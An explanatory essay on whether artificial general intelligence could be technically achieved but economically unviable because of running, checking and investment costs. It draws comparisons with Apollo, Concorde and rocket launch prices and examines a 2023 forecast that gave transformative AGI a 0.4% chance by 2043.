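# Whether AGI's economic value would be limited by cost, reliability and return on investment

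## What does it mean to say that AGI could be built and still not pay?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, whatever it costs to run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are trying to build one, largely with private money. Much of the debate about AGI is about whether and when they will succeed, but whether success would pay is a separate question. A system might match people at almost every kind of desk work and still be so expensive to run, or need so much checking, that hardly anyone used it. For comparison, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the Moon landings in Communications of the ACM as something very expensive that people did a few times, as opposed to something useful that they did cheaply and routinely.

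### The terms

Whether AGI could be built and still not pay depends partly on how AGI is defined. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, with no condition on price. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also goes by ability alone, and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. A system could meet either definition of AGI and still not pay. The same paper mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, a definition that rules out an AGI that does not pay. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorted prominent definitions by what each counts as the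 achievement, and found that the economic ones could not be used to decide whether existing systems qualify without evidence that those systems were replacing labour.

Defining AGI by ability is more useful here because it leaves open whether AGI would be worth its cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a more demanding term, "transformative AGI", for AGI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use at scale.

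*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to forecasters having different targets in mind: capability, deployment or the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time AGI takes to become affordable does not explain this 69-year gap, or at least not all of it, because the earlier milestone, as Aguilera Briones describes it, already required machines to work more cheaply than people.

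A system is technically feasible if it can do a task, and economically viable if using it for that task is worth more than it costs, compared with the best alternative. An AGI would have to compete with cheap, narrow software as well as with staff. A forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, points out that most companies working with machine learning use simple models, because no competent data scientist picks a sophisticated model where a simpler one will do.

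Training cost is what a developer spends to make a model. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal connections to improve its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference cost is the cost of running the finished model each time someone uses it. It is higher for "reasoning" systems, which do more computation per answer because they work through intermediate steps first.

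Training is a one-time cost, while inference adds a cost for every task. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also counts integration, maintenance and human oversight as recurring costs. A developer that has already paid for training has reason to keep a model running as long as customers pay more than the inference cost, even if it never recovers the cost of training.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives an estimate of $197 billion for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle combined in 2024. Return on investment is the gain from an investment relative to its cost, and in AI the customer and the developer each have their own return. Suppose an accounting firm pays $10 for AI work that would have cost $50 in staff time. The firm saves $40,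 but if the developer spent $12 on computing to supply that work, the developer loses $2.

### The showcase argument

The claim that AGI might arrive and remain an expensive demonstration, a showcase, rests on five premises, the last of which carries the conclusion:

1. The first AGI would cost a great deal to run.
2. It would make errors, and finding them would require costly checking.
3. So for most tasks, using it would cost more than it was worth.
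4. Private funders pay for AI development, and they need a return.
5. Without a return they would stop paying before costs fell, and AGI would not come into wide use.

This argument has no canonical statement. People usually make only part of it, in forecasting essays, investment commentary and forum posts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come closest to making all of it. They treat affordability as a separate requirement from invention and set the limit at $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, so "expensive superhuman AGI" doesn't meet their target. They add that if AGI needs enormous numbers of chips, raising the money will be nearly impossible, especially if the return is uncertain. But their forecast runs only to 2043, and they think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after that date. Their argument therefore supports a delay, but not the "never" that premise 5 needs.

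Mocle, who works at the corporate accountability nonprofit Open MIC, combined other parts of the argument in March 2025, writing that generative AI is a commodity whose costs rise with its number of users, that its output is unreliable, and that investors should therefore doubt the returns its makers promise. Mocle was criticizing the chatbots of early 2025, and it is doubtful that the objection extends to AGI. A system that does intellectual work as well as people do would presumably make errors at about the human rate, and employers already pay to check human work. Premise 2 therefore adds a new cost only if an AGI's errors would be harder to spot than a colleague's, or if a system could count as AGI while succeeding only some of the time.

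### When using AI pays

Whether most uses would pay is a matter of arithmetic, and economists and computer scientists have worked out most of the pieces. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from the fact that a language model gets a given problem right only with some probability. If it succeeds half the time, a user needs two attempts on average to get one right answer, so the expected cost of a right answer is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. They then compare this with the cost of hiring a qualified expert. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, a study from the carmaker BMW and two Munich universities, add the cost of a person checking each attempt. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, stress a further item,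 the fixed cost of developing a system for a particular job, which can exceed the labour it saves unless many users or many tasks share it. Put together, these give a break-even condition. Using AI is worthwhile when

(c + v)/p + F/N < h

where c is the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, p the chance that it succeeds, F the fixed cost of adopting the system, N the number of tasks over which the user spreads that cost, and h what a person would cost for the same task. Premise 1 of the showcase argument is the claim that c is large. Premise 2 is the claim that v is large and p is well below one.

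Suppose a person costs $100 per task. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $20, and half the attempts succeed. The firm spent $50,000 to adopt the system and has 5,000 such tasks, so adoption adds $10 per task. The AI's cost per finished task is then ($10 + $20)/0.5 + $10 = $70, and the firm saves $30. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | c | v | p | F/N | AI cost per finished task | Against $100 for a person |
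|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 | $20 | 50% | $10 | $70 | pays |
| Very expensive to run | $200 | $20 | 50% | $10 | $450 | does not pay |
| Less reliable | $10 | $20 | 25% | $10 | $130 | does not pay |
| Only 1,000 tasks | $10 | $20 | 50% | $50 | $110 | does not pay |
| Free to run, hard to check | $0 | $50 | 50% | $10 | $110 | does not pay |

In the very expensive case, the system starts to pay once an attempt costs less than $25, an eightfold fall. Cheaper computing could bring that about in time, but it could not help in the last row's case, where computing is already free. High running costs and high checking costs, which are grouped together in the showcase argument, are therefore different obstacles. The claim that AGI would fail to pay for a long time is easier to defend on the basis of checking costs than running costs.

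Sturm and colleagues studied a small real case, using questions drawn from BMW's vehicle-defect reports. They assumed that an employee's answer costs $1 and that checking an AI answer costs 10 cents, so even a free model must be right at least one time in ten to break even. A language model with no adaptation to the company's material failed so often that the expected cost of an answer was $1.43. Letting models search the relevant documents first made each attempt more expensive but lowered the cost per right answer, because the models failed less often. The study used models from 2024, so the dollar figure has little bearing on current systems, but the trade-off between c and p is general. Checking can also be a noticeable expense even when it takes only seconds. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, allows 20 seconds of a reviewer's time per image at $50 an hour, which adds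 about 28 cents to the cost of generating the image.

The condition makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats attempts as independent, as Erol and colleagues do, but a model that misunderstands a task may fail at it in the same way every time. It assumes that the check catches every error. It also assumes that the user retries until the AI succeeds, when many people would give up and do the job by hand. Sturm and colleagues include giving up in their formula. Working through the algebra shows that, fixed costs aside, an attempt is worth making whenever its cost, c + v, is less than p times h, theKEY chance of success multiplied by the saving. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't change this threshold, but it does change the total saving, and so how quickly the saving covers the fixed cost.

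A more serious problem for the showcase argument is that users can skip the check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model work as safe to hand over only if a machine can do it for less than the going wage and a person can verify the result within the task's checking budget. Where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, they expect firms to use AI anyway, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the harm from unnoticed errors. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, but if it is right, expensive checking leads firms to use AI without checking its work rather than to avoid using it, so premise 3 does not follow from premise 2.

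Whether AGI pays also depends on whether using it means giving it whole tasks or only parts of them. Li and colleagues find that moving an AI system from good to near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more than reaching good accuracy did, so a firm often does best to give the AI part of a task and leave the rest to people. Their estimates come from computer vision, though they expect the logic to hold for language models too. Handing whole tasks to an AGI could therefore rarely pay, even if AGI does some of the work in almost every office.

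### Three outcomes

"AGI would not pay" can describe three futures. In the first, AGI never comes into wide use. In the second, it comes into wide use late, after costs have fallen. In the third, AGI is widely used, but the people who financed it lose money. Each future requires different premises, some of which conflict.

| Premise | No wide use | Delayed wide use | Wide use at a loss to investors |
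|---|---|---|---|
| High running or checking costs (1, 2) | true, and lasting | true at first | not required |
| Most uses do not pay the user (3) | true, and lasting | true at first | false |
| Funders need a return (4) | true | not required | not required |
| Funding ends before costs fall, for good (5) | true | false | false |

Only the first column is the showcase argument itself, and it requires the most to be true. Costs must start high, investors must lose patience before costs fall, and nobody else, including governments and companies with profits from other businesses, can step in to complete the work.

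A much weaker claim is that wide use of AGI would only be delayed. According to *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), a task ordinarily becomes technically automatable first and cheap enough to be worth automating later, and firms then adopt the technology gradually. The length of the delay depends on how far costs start above the human level and how fast they fall. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, reports that the cost per puzzle fell about 390-fold between two OpenAI systems, o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The later system still cost $11.64 a puzzle, compared with 30 to 60 cents for a person. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that running costs can be significant in the short run but doubts that they persist, because the price of reaching any given level of ability drops so quickly.

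AGI can be widely used at a loss to its developers only if premise 3 is false, because people would not use the system unless they gained from it. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on AI investment, argues for this outcome, in which AI companies compete prices down, consumers benefit, and the investors who put in trillions get no return. In the break-even condition, the user's c is the price the developer charges, which may have little to do with what the developer spent. A developer can charge less than its inference cost, but only while investors cover the difference. It can also charge more than its inference cost and still never recover what it spent on training and data centres, in which case whoever owns the machines still has good reason to keep them running. A crash in the value of AI companies would therefore be weak evidence for the showcase argument, since we would expect the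 same crash if AGI were cheap, useful and sold by too many competitors.

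## What does the comparison with the Apollo programme show?

NASA landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has landed there since. Jason Gorman, the founder of the software training company Codemanship, compared AI with that history in a June 2025 blog post, *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. “Space Race”?*. Gorman grew up hearing people talk about Moon cities and space hotels as if they were a few years away. According to Gorman, the people funding space exploration then decided it wasn't worth the money, and AI's increasingly impatient investors may soon decide the same about AI.

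The showcase argument uses Apollo as the precedent for its premises 4 and 5. Apollo shows that an ability can exist for half a century without becoming cheap or common. But the people who paid for it never expected their money back, so it is a poor guide to what investors do when a product disappoints them. Concorde and the history of rocket prices, which also come up in these discussions, are more relevant.

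### What Apollo cost and why it ended

The US government spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which draws on NASA's budget documents. About two-thirds went to rockets and spacecraft. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) puts the peak at roughly $42 billion a year and the total up to the first landing at about $290 billion, both adjusted for inflation. The government therefore spent most of the money before anyone walked on the Moon, much as an AI developer pays for training before it has a model to sell.

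President Kennedy set the goal in spring 1961, after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. In a White House meeting that he recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space", and explained that the Soviet Union had made the race a test of the two systems. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes Apollo as a political decision to achieve a political goal. Kennedy was unsure how long that political goal would justify the expense. The JFK Library (2011) quotes him telling Webb in September 1963 that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt".

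Support faded soon after the first landing. According to NASA, it dropped Apollo 20 in January 1970, and budget limits forced it to cancel two more missions that September. *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, records that Apollo's budget fell by nearly half, to under $1 billion, although much of that fall was expected once development work ended. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, says that public enthusiasm waned as early as the second landing, when the flights began to seem routine.

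In *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, the historian John Logsdon (2014) argues that President Nixon played a large part in ending the Apollo programme. By December 1969 Nixon was telling associates that he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. After an explosion nearly killed the Apollo 13 crew in April 1970, he feared that a later flight would end in deaths, and in 1971 he tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 until advisers talked him out of it. The White House had also announced that space would have to compete with other national priorities for money. NASA's final statement on the subject, in its 1973 budget proposal, was that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished."

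Cost was one of several reasons Apollo ended, and it mattered because further spending would have achieved so little. The US government, Apollo's only funder, had already paid for development and got what it wanted, and there were no customers to cover the running costs.

### Moonshots and networks

Haigh's essay in Communications of the ACM is about this difference, though it criticises Google, not AGI. Google's research lab X called itself a "moonshot factory", and Haigh objected that a real moonshot means spending a fortune on something extremely difficult with no direct economic return. X's head, Astro Teller, had said that the lab gave up on a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million to design and build. NASA's managers, by contrast, would choose the better-proven and more expensive of two workable designs.

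Haigh's counterexample is ARPANET, the government-funded computer network that grew into the Internet. Its first four nodes went live a few months after the first Moon landing, and by 1972 it linked around 30 sites. By the time Apollo formally closed, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding. People could use it immediately, and it became more useful when email arrived, which its builders had not used to justify the network. ARPANET kept changing to suit its users, whereas Apollo had met its objective by the time the first crew got home.

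AI resembles Apollo in cost and ARPANET in use. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, several times Apollo's cost after inflation. Yet people pay to use each generation of models while developers work on the next. Haigh's two cases differ in both cost and usefulness, so comparing them doesn't show which factor decided their fate. My guess is usefulness, but a project that was both expensive and useful provides better evidence.

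### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, carried paying passengers for 27 years. In 1962 the two governments agreed to split the development cost equally, and they expected it to be £150–170 million. Their treaty had no cost ceiling or cancellation clause, according to a history of the project from San José State University. In 1980 a British minister gave Parliament an estimate of £1,134 million (Hansard, 1980). Inflation explains part of that sevenfold rise.

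The governments also lost money building the aircraft. According to *Concorde History*, the 16 production aircraft cost £654 million and sales recovered £278 million. No airline would buy the last five, so British Airways and Air France got them for £1 or one franc.

Concorde did better financially in service. A minister said in Hansard (1984) that British Airways had built up an operating surplus on Concorde, of which the state's share was £7.2 million. By then the state had reimbursed £574 million of development spending. *Concorde History* says that the governments subsidised operations until 1984, whereas the minister said that the state paid nothing towards the airline's operating costs. The two accounts probably differ because the state paid for technical support of the aircraft in service until British Airways took over that bill in April 1984. Another minister confirmed in Hansard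 (1986) that operating revenue had made no direct contribution to the development costs.

The airlines retired Concorde in 2003. CBS News reported that both blamed falling demand and rising maintenance costs. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus, which supplied the spare parts, had forecast maintenance costs £40 million higher than the airlines had projected.

Concorde lost its funders' money but stayed in use because fares covered the cost of flying aircraft that somebody else had paid for. But it never came into wide use. Each aircraft cost about £41 million to build, and writing off the development costs didn't reduce that. For AGI, the equivalent of another aircraft is the set of chips that runs another copy of the model. If each copy needed so much hardware that customers wouldn't pay for more copies, AGI could end up like Concorde, with only a few copies serving people for whom price matters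 little.

### How long launch stayed expensive

If the first AGI is expensive, a lot depends on how long it stays expensive. Rockets are a discouraging precedent. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Harry Jones, 2018), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, compares the cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit on different rockets, assuming a full load.

| Rocket | First launch | Cost per kilogram, 2018 dollars |
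|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 1957 | $894,700 |
| Saturn V (Apollo) | 1968 | $5,200 |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | $61,700 |
| Falcon 9 | 2010 | $2,720 |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | $1,410 |

Launch costs fell enormously in the first decade of spaceflight, then barely changed from 1970 to 2000, when they averaged about $18,500 per kilogram. The reusable Shuttle cost twelve times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V before it, and a rocket at about half the Saturn V's cost per kilogram took 42 years to arrive. Jones finds almost no decline up to 2005, while Roberts, in *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit*, a dataset from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds a gradual one. Both date the steep fall to the years after 2005. Roberts warns that figures for older rockets sometimes include research and development, so the comparison is rough.

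Jones blames institutions more than physics for the delay. American launch providers faced little competition, and their main customers, NASA and the military, wanted reliability and had little reason to press for lower prices. The Shuttle needed a standing workforce of about 11,000 people, however rarely it flew. Jones cites an earlier study suggesting that engineers could have cut the Saturn V's cost fivefold, to about the level of the Falcon Heavy. If so, cheap launch was technically possible but lacked a provider who would gain from it. SpaceX became that provider, and developed the Falcon 9 for an estimated $443 million, when NASA's cost model predicted $1,383 million under traditional contracting.

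When Jones was writing, reusing rockets had not yet lowered launch costs, though engineers had long expected it to make launch cheap. Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?* gives a 2026 price of about $3,000 per kilogram on a reused Falcon 9, which is only slightly below the 2018 figure after inflation. But this is the price customers pay, and SpaceX may be keeping much of what it saves.

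Even cheap launches have not made travel to the Moon routine. Dreier projects that NASA will have spent about $105 billion on Artemis, its current Moon programme, by the first landing, planned for 2028. That is far less than Apollo cost, but still more than any private traveller would pay.

The showcase argument can point to space launch, where cost halved only once in four decades. Launch also suggests looking at whether AI suppliers compete on price and whether their customers care about it. Both are true today. The cost per puzzle fell about 390-fold between two OpenAI systems, a much faster fall than in launch, although a drop in the price of existing abilities doesn't guarantee that the first AGI will be affordable at the start.

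### Where the comparison breaks down

In a 2024 forum exchange, one commenter offered aerospace as a case where extrapolating from rapid progress had failed, but did not think AI was likely to go the same way. In 1961, a magazine writer had extrapolated the historical trend in travel speeds to faster-than-light travel by 1982. The commenter listed what happened instead around 1972. Moon flights ended, the United States cancelled its supersonic airliner and a nuclear rocket, and the Boeing 747 began three decades as the largest passenger plane. The list also included Concorde, which did not enter service until 1976.

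Another commenter replied that AGI's economic returns are obvious and far greater than Concorde's. The commenter added that many of the people racing to build it have motives beyond money, in some cases close to religious ones, and that people built the pyramids without any concern for efficiency. The argument about motives is stronger than the one about returns. Non-commercial motives could get an AGI built, but they wouldn't make an accounting firm use it. The huge market for intellectual work shows how much there is to gain if AGI is cheaper than people, but whether it would be cheaper is the point in dispute.

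A better reason to expect AGI to have customers is that intellectual work keeps its value when it is repeated. The thousandth tax return is worth as much to the person who needs it as the first was to somebody else. Apollo, by contrast, produced prestige and 381 kilograms of rock, and most of the prestige came from the first landing, so there was little left to gain by the sixth. In his post, Gorman denied that language models had found any use that came close to justifying their cost. In August 2026 he was a guest on SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), where he gave advice on how teams should introduce AI tools. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be worth buying for its users even if its investors don't recover their money.

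Software also survives the end of its funding better than a space programme does. Every Moon flight used up a rocket, and Scientific American's *Down to Earth* describes how hardware from the cancelled missions became museum exhibits. A trained model can be copied and run again. Gorman anticipates this reply and asks who would host the model, adding that its users would be stuck with an old version of the Python programming language forever. Hosting does cost money. The objection about stale knowledge is fair for the chatbots of 2025 but weak for AGI, because learning a new version of a programming language is part of people's intellectual work, and a system that couldn't do it would hardly count as AGI.

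Apollo had a fixed goal, and its funder stopped paying once the goal was met. AI developers sell each model and can put the revenue towards the next, which makes a sudden end to funding less likely. But this also creates a risk that Apollo didn't face, because if cheaper, narrower systems already do most of the work that customers will pay for, the last step to AGI might add too little revenue to cover its cost.

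In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans contrasts AGI with Apollo. NASA had theories of gravity and rocket engineering and knew how far away the Moon was, but nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence, or knows why language models work so well or how much further they have to go. Evans expects AI to become more software and more automation, like earlier waves. His doubt is about technical feasibility, but it also makes the cost of AGI hard to estimate. In November 1962 the White House budget office could estimate that Apollo would cost $16.4 billion through 1967. Investors in AGI have no basis for such an estimate, so they can't know how patient they will need to be.

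Gorman's comparison is most useful for judging whether private funders will support AGI for long enough, because they need a return and can leave. X gave up on its airship over a $200 million cost, and a $30 million prize for the first private robot landing on the Moon expired unclaimed after 11 years. But private companies sometimes make enormous bets on products they expect to sell. Haigh notes that IBM reportedly committed twice its annual revenue in the 1960s to a new line of computers, the System/360. So far, companies are still making such bets on AI. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $359 billion the year before.

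Governments could also fund AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a public AGI programme modelled on Apollo, which they note took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They credit Apollo with technological spin-offs and with helping to start the commercial launch industry. There is good evidence for the spin-offs. Haigh recounts that each Apollo guidance computer used about 5,000 simple microchips, and that this demand helped bring the price of a chip down from around $1,000 to about $20. The claim about launch is harder to accept, because launch prices stayed high for decades while governments were the main customers. Public money could therefore fund AGI through years without a profit, but it might also weaken the pressure to make it cheap. Unlike Apollo, however, Chessen and Martell's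 plan aims at wide use. It includes local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, modelled on the ones that brought new methods to American farmers.

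## How have forecasters estimated whether AGI would be affordable?

AGI does not exist, so nobody can measure what an hour of its work would cost. Most forecasters either leave cost out or include a price in their definition of AGI and then estimate when a system will meet it. The most detailed estimate of affordability is in a 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. The lowest of the ten probabilities behind that figure was 16%, for running costs falling far enough.

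### Definitions with and without a price

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took their price condition, "roughly human cost or less", from the rules of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, which they entered.

Other forecasters set no price. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes the first requirement, which is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone that an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In 2026 one of the group's forecasters moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028. The company's choice depends partly on cost, but the milestone covers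 only one occupation, at companies that can use their own models without paying another company's markup.

If the first AGI cost $500 an hour to run, it could meet Anthropic's requirement but would fail the contest's. It could also pass the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, if enough customers had work worth more than $500 an hour. A much cheaper AGI could fail the profit test if competition pushed its price down to its cost.

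The contest's price condition greatly affects the forecast. The paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. In the discussion there, Sanders wrote that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by then. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the paper's most persistent critic on the forum, called the contest's definition "relatively extreme".

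### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders break transformative AGI into ten events and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones occur. They use $25 an hour as shorthand for the cost of human labor.

| Event, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
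| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1%, and the last five to 38%. The 40% for learning comes largely from experience with self-driving cars, which need practice on real roads that a company can't replace by buying more chips. Robots are on the list because the contest's definition covered physical work. Sanders doubted that cheap intelligence would be enough to automate such work, because many people around the world would gladly control robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them to. An AGI that did only intellectual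 work would not need robots, and dropping that step raises the total to about 0.7%.

### Where the 16% comes from

The cost estimate starts with the computing needed to match a human brain. Sanders estimated that matching one synapse, a connection between nerve cells, would take about a million operations per second. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so matching all of them would take 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second.

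Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that that much computing cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times the $25 limit, so they treated brains as about 100,000 times more cost-efficient than computers. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of at most about 100 by 2043. That would reduce the $2.5 million figure to $25,000 an hour, which is still 1,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, software would have to do the brain's work with a thousandth of the computing.

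They thought this possible but unlikely. Their forecast allows for AGI needing anywhere from a ten-thousandth of the computing in their brain estimate to ten thousand times as much. Sanders explained on the forum that the range was for AGIs built by 2043, which would be horribly inefficient by later standards. They averaged over the combinations of hardware progress and computing need and got a probability of 16%, close to the probability they gave to AGI needing no more than a thousandth of their brain estimate.

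The result also depends on the $25-an-hour limit. Running cost is proportional to computing, so raising the limit to $250 has the same effect as cutting the computing requirement tenfold. In the model, each tenfold change adds about ten percentage points to the chance of meeting the limit, which makes the chance of AGI about 26% at $250 an hour or less and about 36% at $2,500 or less. Some lawyers charge more than $250 an hour, so AGI could miss the $25 limit, which the model gives an 84% chance, and still have paying users.

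Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that cost is irrelevant when AGI has to do a decisive task only once. A government that needed one vaccine design in an emergency would not compare the AGI's hourly rate with a biologist's wage. An AGI too expensive for office work could therefore matter a great deal even if it were rarely used.

### How much the brain estimate matters

The table changes the probability of the cost step and leaves the other nine alone.

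| Assumption | Cost step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 16% | 0.4% |
| Brain estimate ten times lower | about 26% | 0.6% |
| Brain estimate a hundred times lower | about 36% | 0.9% |
| Brain estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 | about 66% | 1.6% |
| Running cost certain to fall below $25 | 100% | 2.5% |

Even if computing were free, the paper's estimate of the probability of transformative AGI would be 2.5%, so its headline figure is weak evidence that cost is the main obstacle. The 16% estimate is the relevant figure for the showcase argument, and it depends heavily on the brain estimate.

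The figure of 10^15 comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise his range as 10^15 to 10^21 operations per second, and their own estimate is at the top of it. At the 2023 prices they use, 10^15 operations per second cost $2.50 an hour, and 10^16 cost $25. If the low end is right, enough computing to match a brain was already affordable in 2023. The cost step would then be uncertain only because the first AGIs might use computing much less efficiently than brains do.

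Christiano argued that the high estimate conflicts with what computers could already do. The estimate implied that matching the brain's visual system would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet software had already matched people on a range of visual tasks. He also guessed that driving uses about a tenth of the brain. If so, even an AI a thousand times more efficient than the estimate implied would need 10^16 operations per second to drive, while self-driving cars used about 10^14.

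Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted changing the forecast. Sanders noted that self-driving cars took far longer to learn than people do and coped badly with unfamiliar roads, crowded parking lots and a firefighter waving them around a burning car. Learning as fast as people and handling unfamiliar situations might take orders of magnitude more computing. This reasonably supports a wide range, but not one centred on 10^20. Sanders accepted that arguments about the brain could lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would add 10 to 20 points to the cost step.

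An earlier forecast based on the brain has also turned out too pessimistic. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AGI, not to run one, and put its arrival around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* judges her premises "impressively correct" but her date twenty years too late. Since AGI has not arrived, this verdict is partly a forecast. On that account, her main error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the computing AGI requires was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Either mistake, if carried over to running costs, would make AGI look more expensive than it will be.

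### Whether the ten steps should be multiplied

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small product. Several commenters on their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, objected to what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster makes an event look improbable by listing enough stages and neglecting routes that skip some of them. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. Raising that to 79% would lift the result from 0.4% to 10%, so a moderate bias toward low estimates at each step could explain most of why the paper's forecast is so low. One commenter defended the method, noting that businesses predict sales fairly well by multiplying conversion rates.

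Christiano objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, their sum also has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is only 1 in 32. Very efficient algorithms could likewise make up for slow growth in chip production. Sanders replied that each estimate already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that the paper averaged over a wide range of computing needs. That reply is fair for the cost step, where cheap chips and efficient software do compensate for each other. It is less convincing for the list as a whole, since an AGI that needed very little computing might not require a massive expansion of chip production.

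A related complaint was that the steps depend on one another. For example, cheap AGI and large-scale chip production would probably occur together. Sanders agreed and said that the 46% estimate for chips already reflected this and would otherwise have been much lower.

The most damaging criticism came from a commenter who noticed that the paper lists events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. The commenter suggested an international race to AGI, an investment boom, and an expensive superintelligent AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of making AGI arrive by the deadline when it otherwise wouldn't, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still above 3%. Sanders conceded that including such scenarios gives much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so".

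The last of those events matters for the showcase argument, because AGI might not remain a showcase for long if a version too expensive for ordinary work can do research that makes its successors cheaper. Christiano thought that automating research would greatly shorten the path to transformative AGI. Sanders expected a smaller effect, because companies already choose not to hire millions of smart people to do AI research. On this view, money and computing power limit the research, and an AGI that costs as much as a person would not ease either limit.

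Another commenter replied that such an AGI would be worth three or four people, since it could work around the clock and share what it learned with other copies. Sanders answered that if research depends equally on labour and capital, even a fourfold gain in labour might not be transformative. In the standard economic model, output would then grow with the square root of labour, so four times the labour would double the research. That doubling could considerably shorten the time needed to close the gap of five orders of magnitude.

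### The forecast in late 2026

The 2043 deadline now looks less tight than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Current opinion on when AGI will arrive ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). Many of the ten probabilities are low because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period. Sanders noted that a war or a depression would be much less likely to delay an early AGI past the deadline. An early arrival would also leave more years to cut running costs. When a commenter asked about 2053, Sanders guessed about 3%, calling the ten extra years "a huge advantage". The paper gives 41% by 2100.

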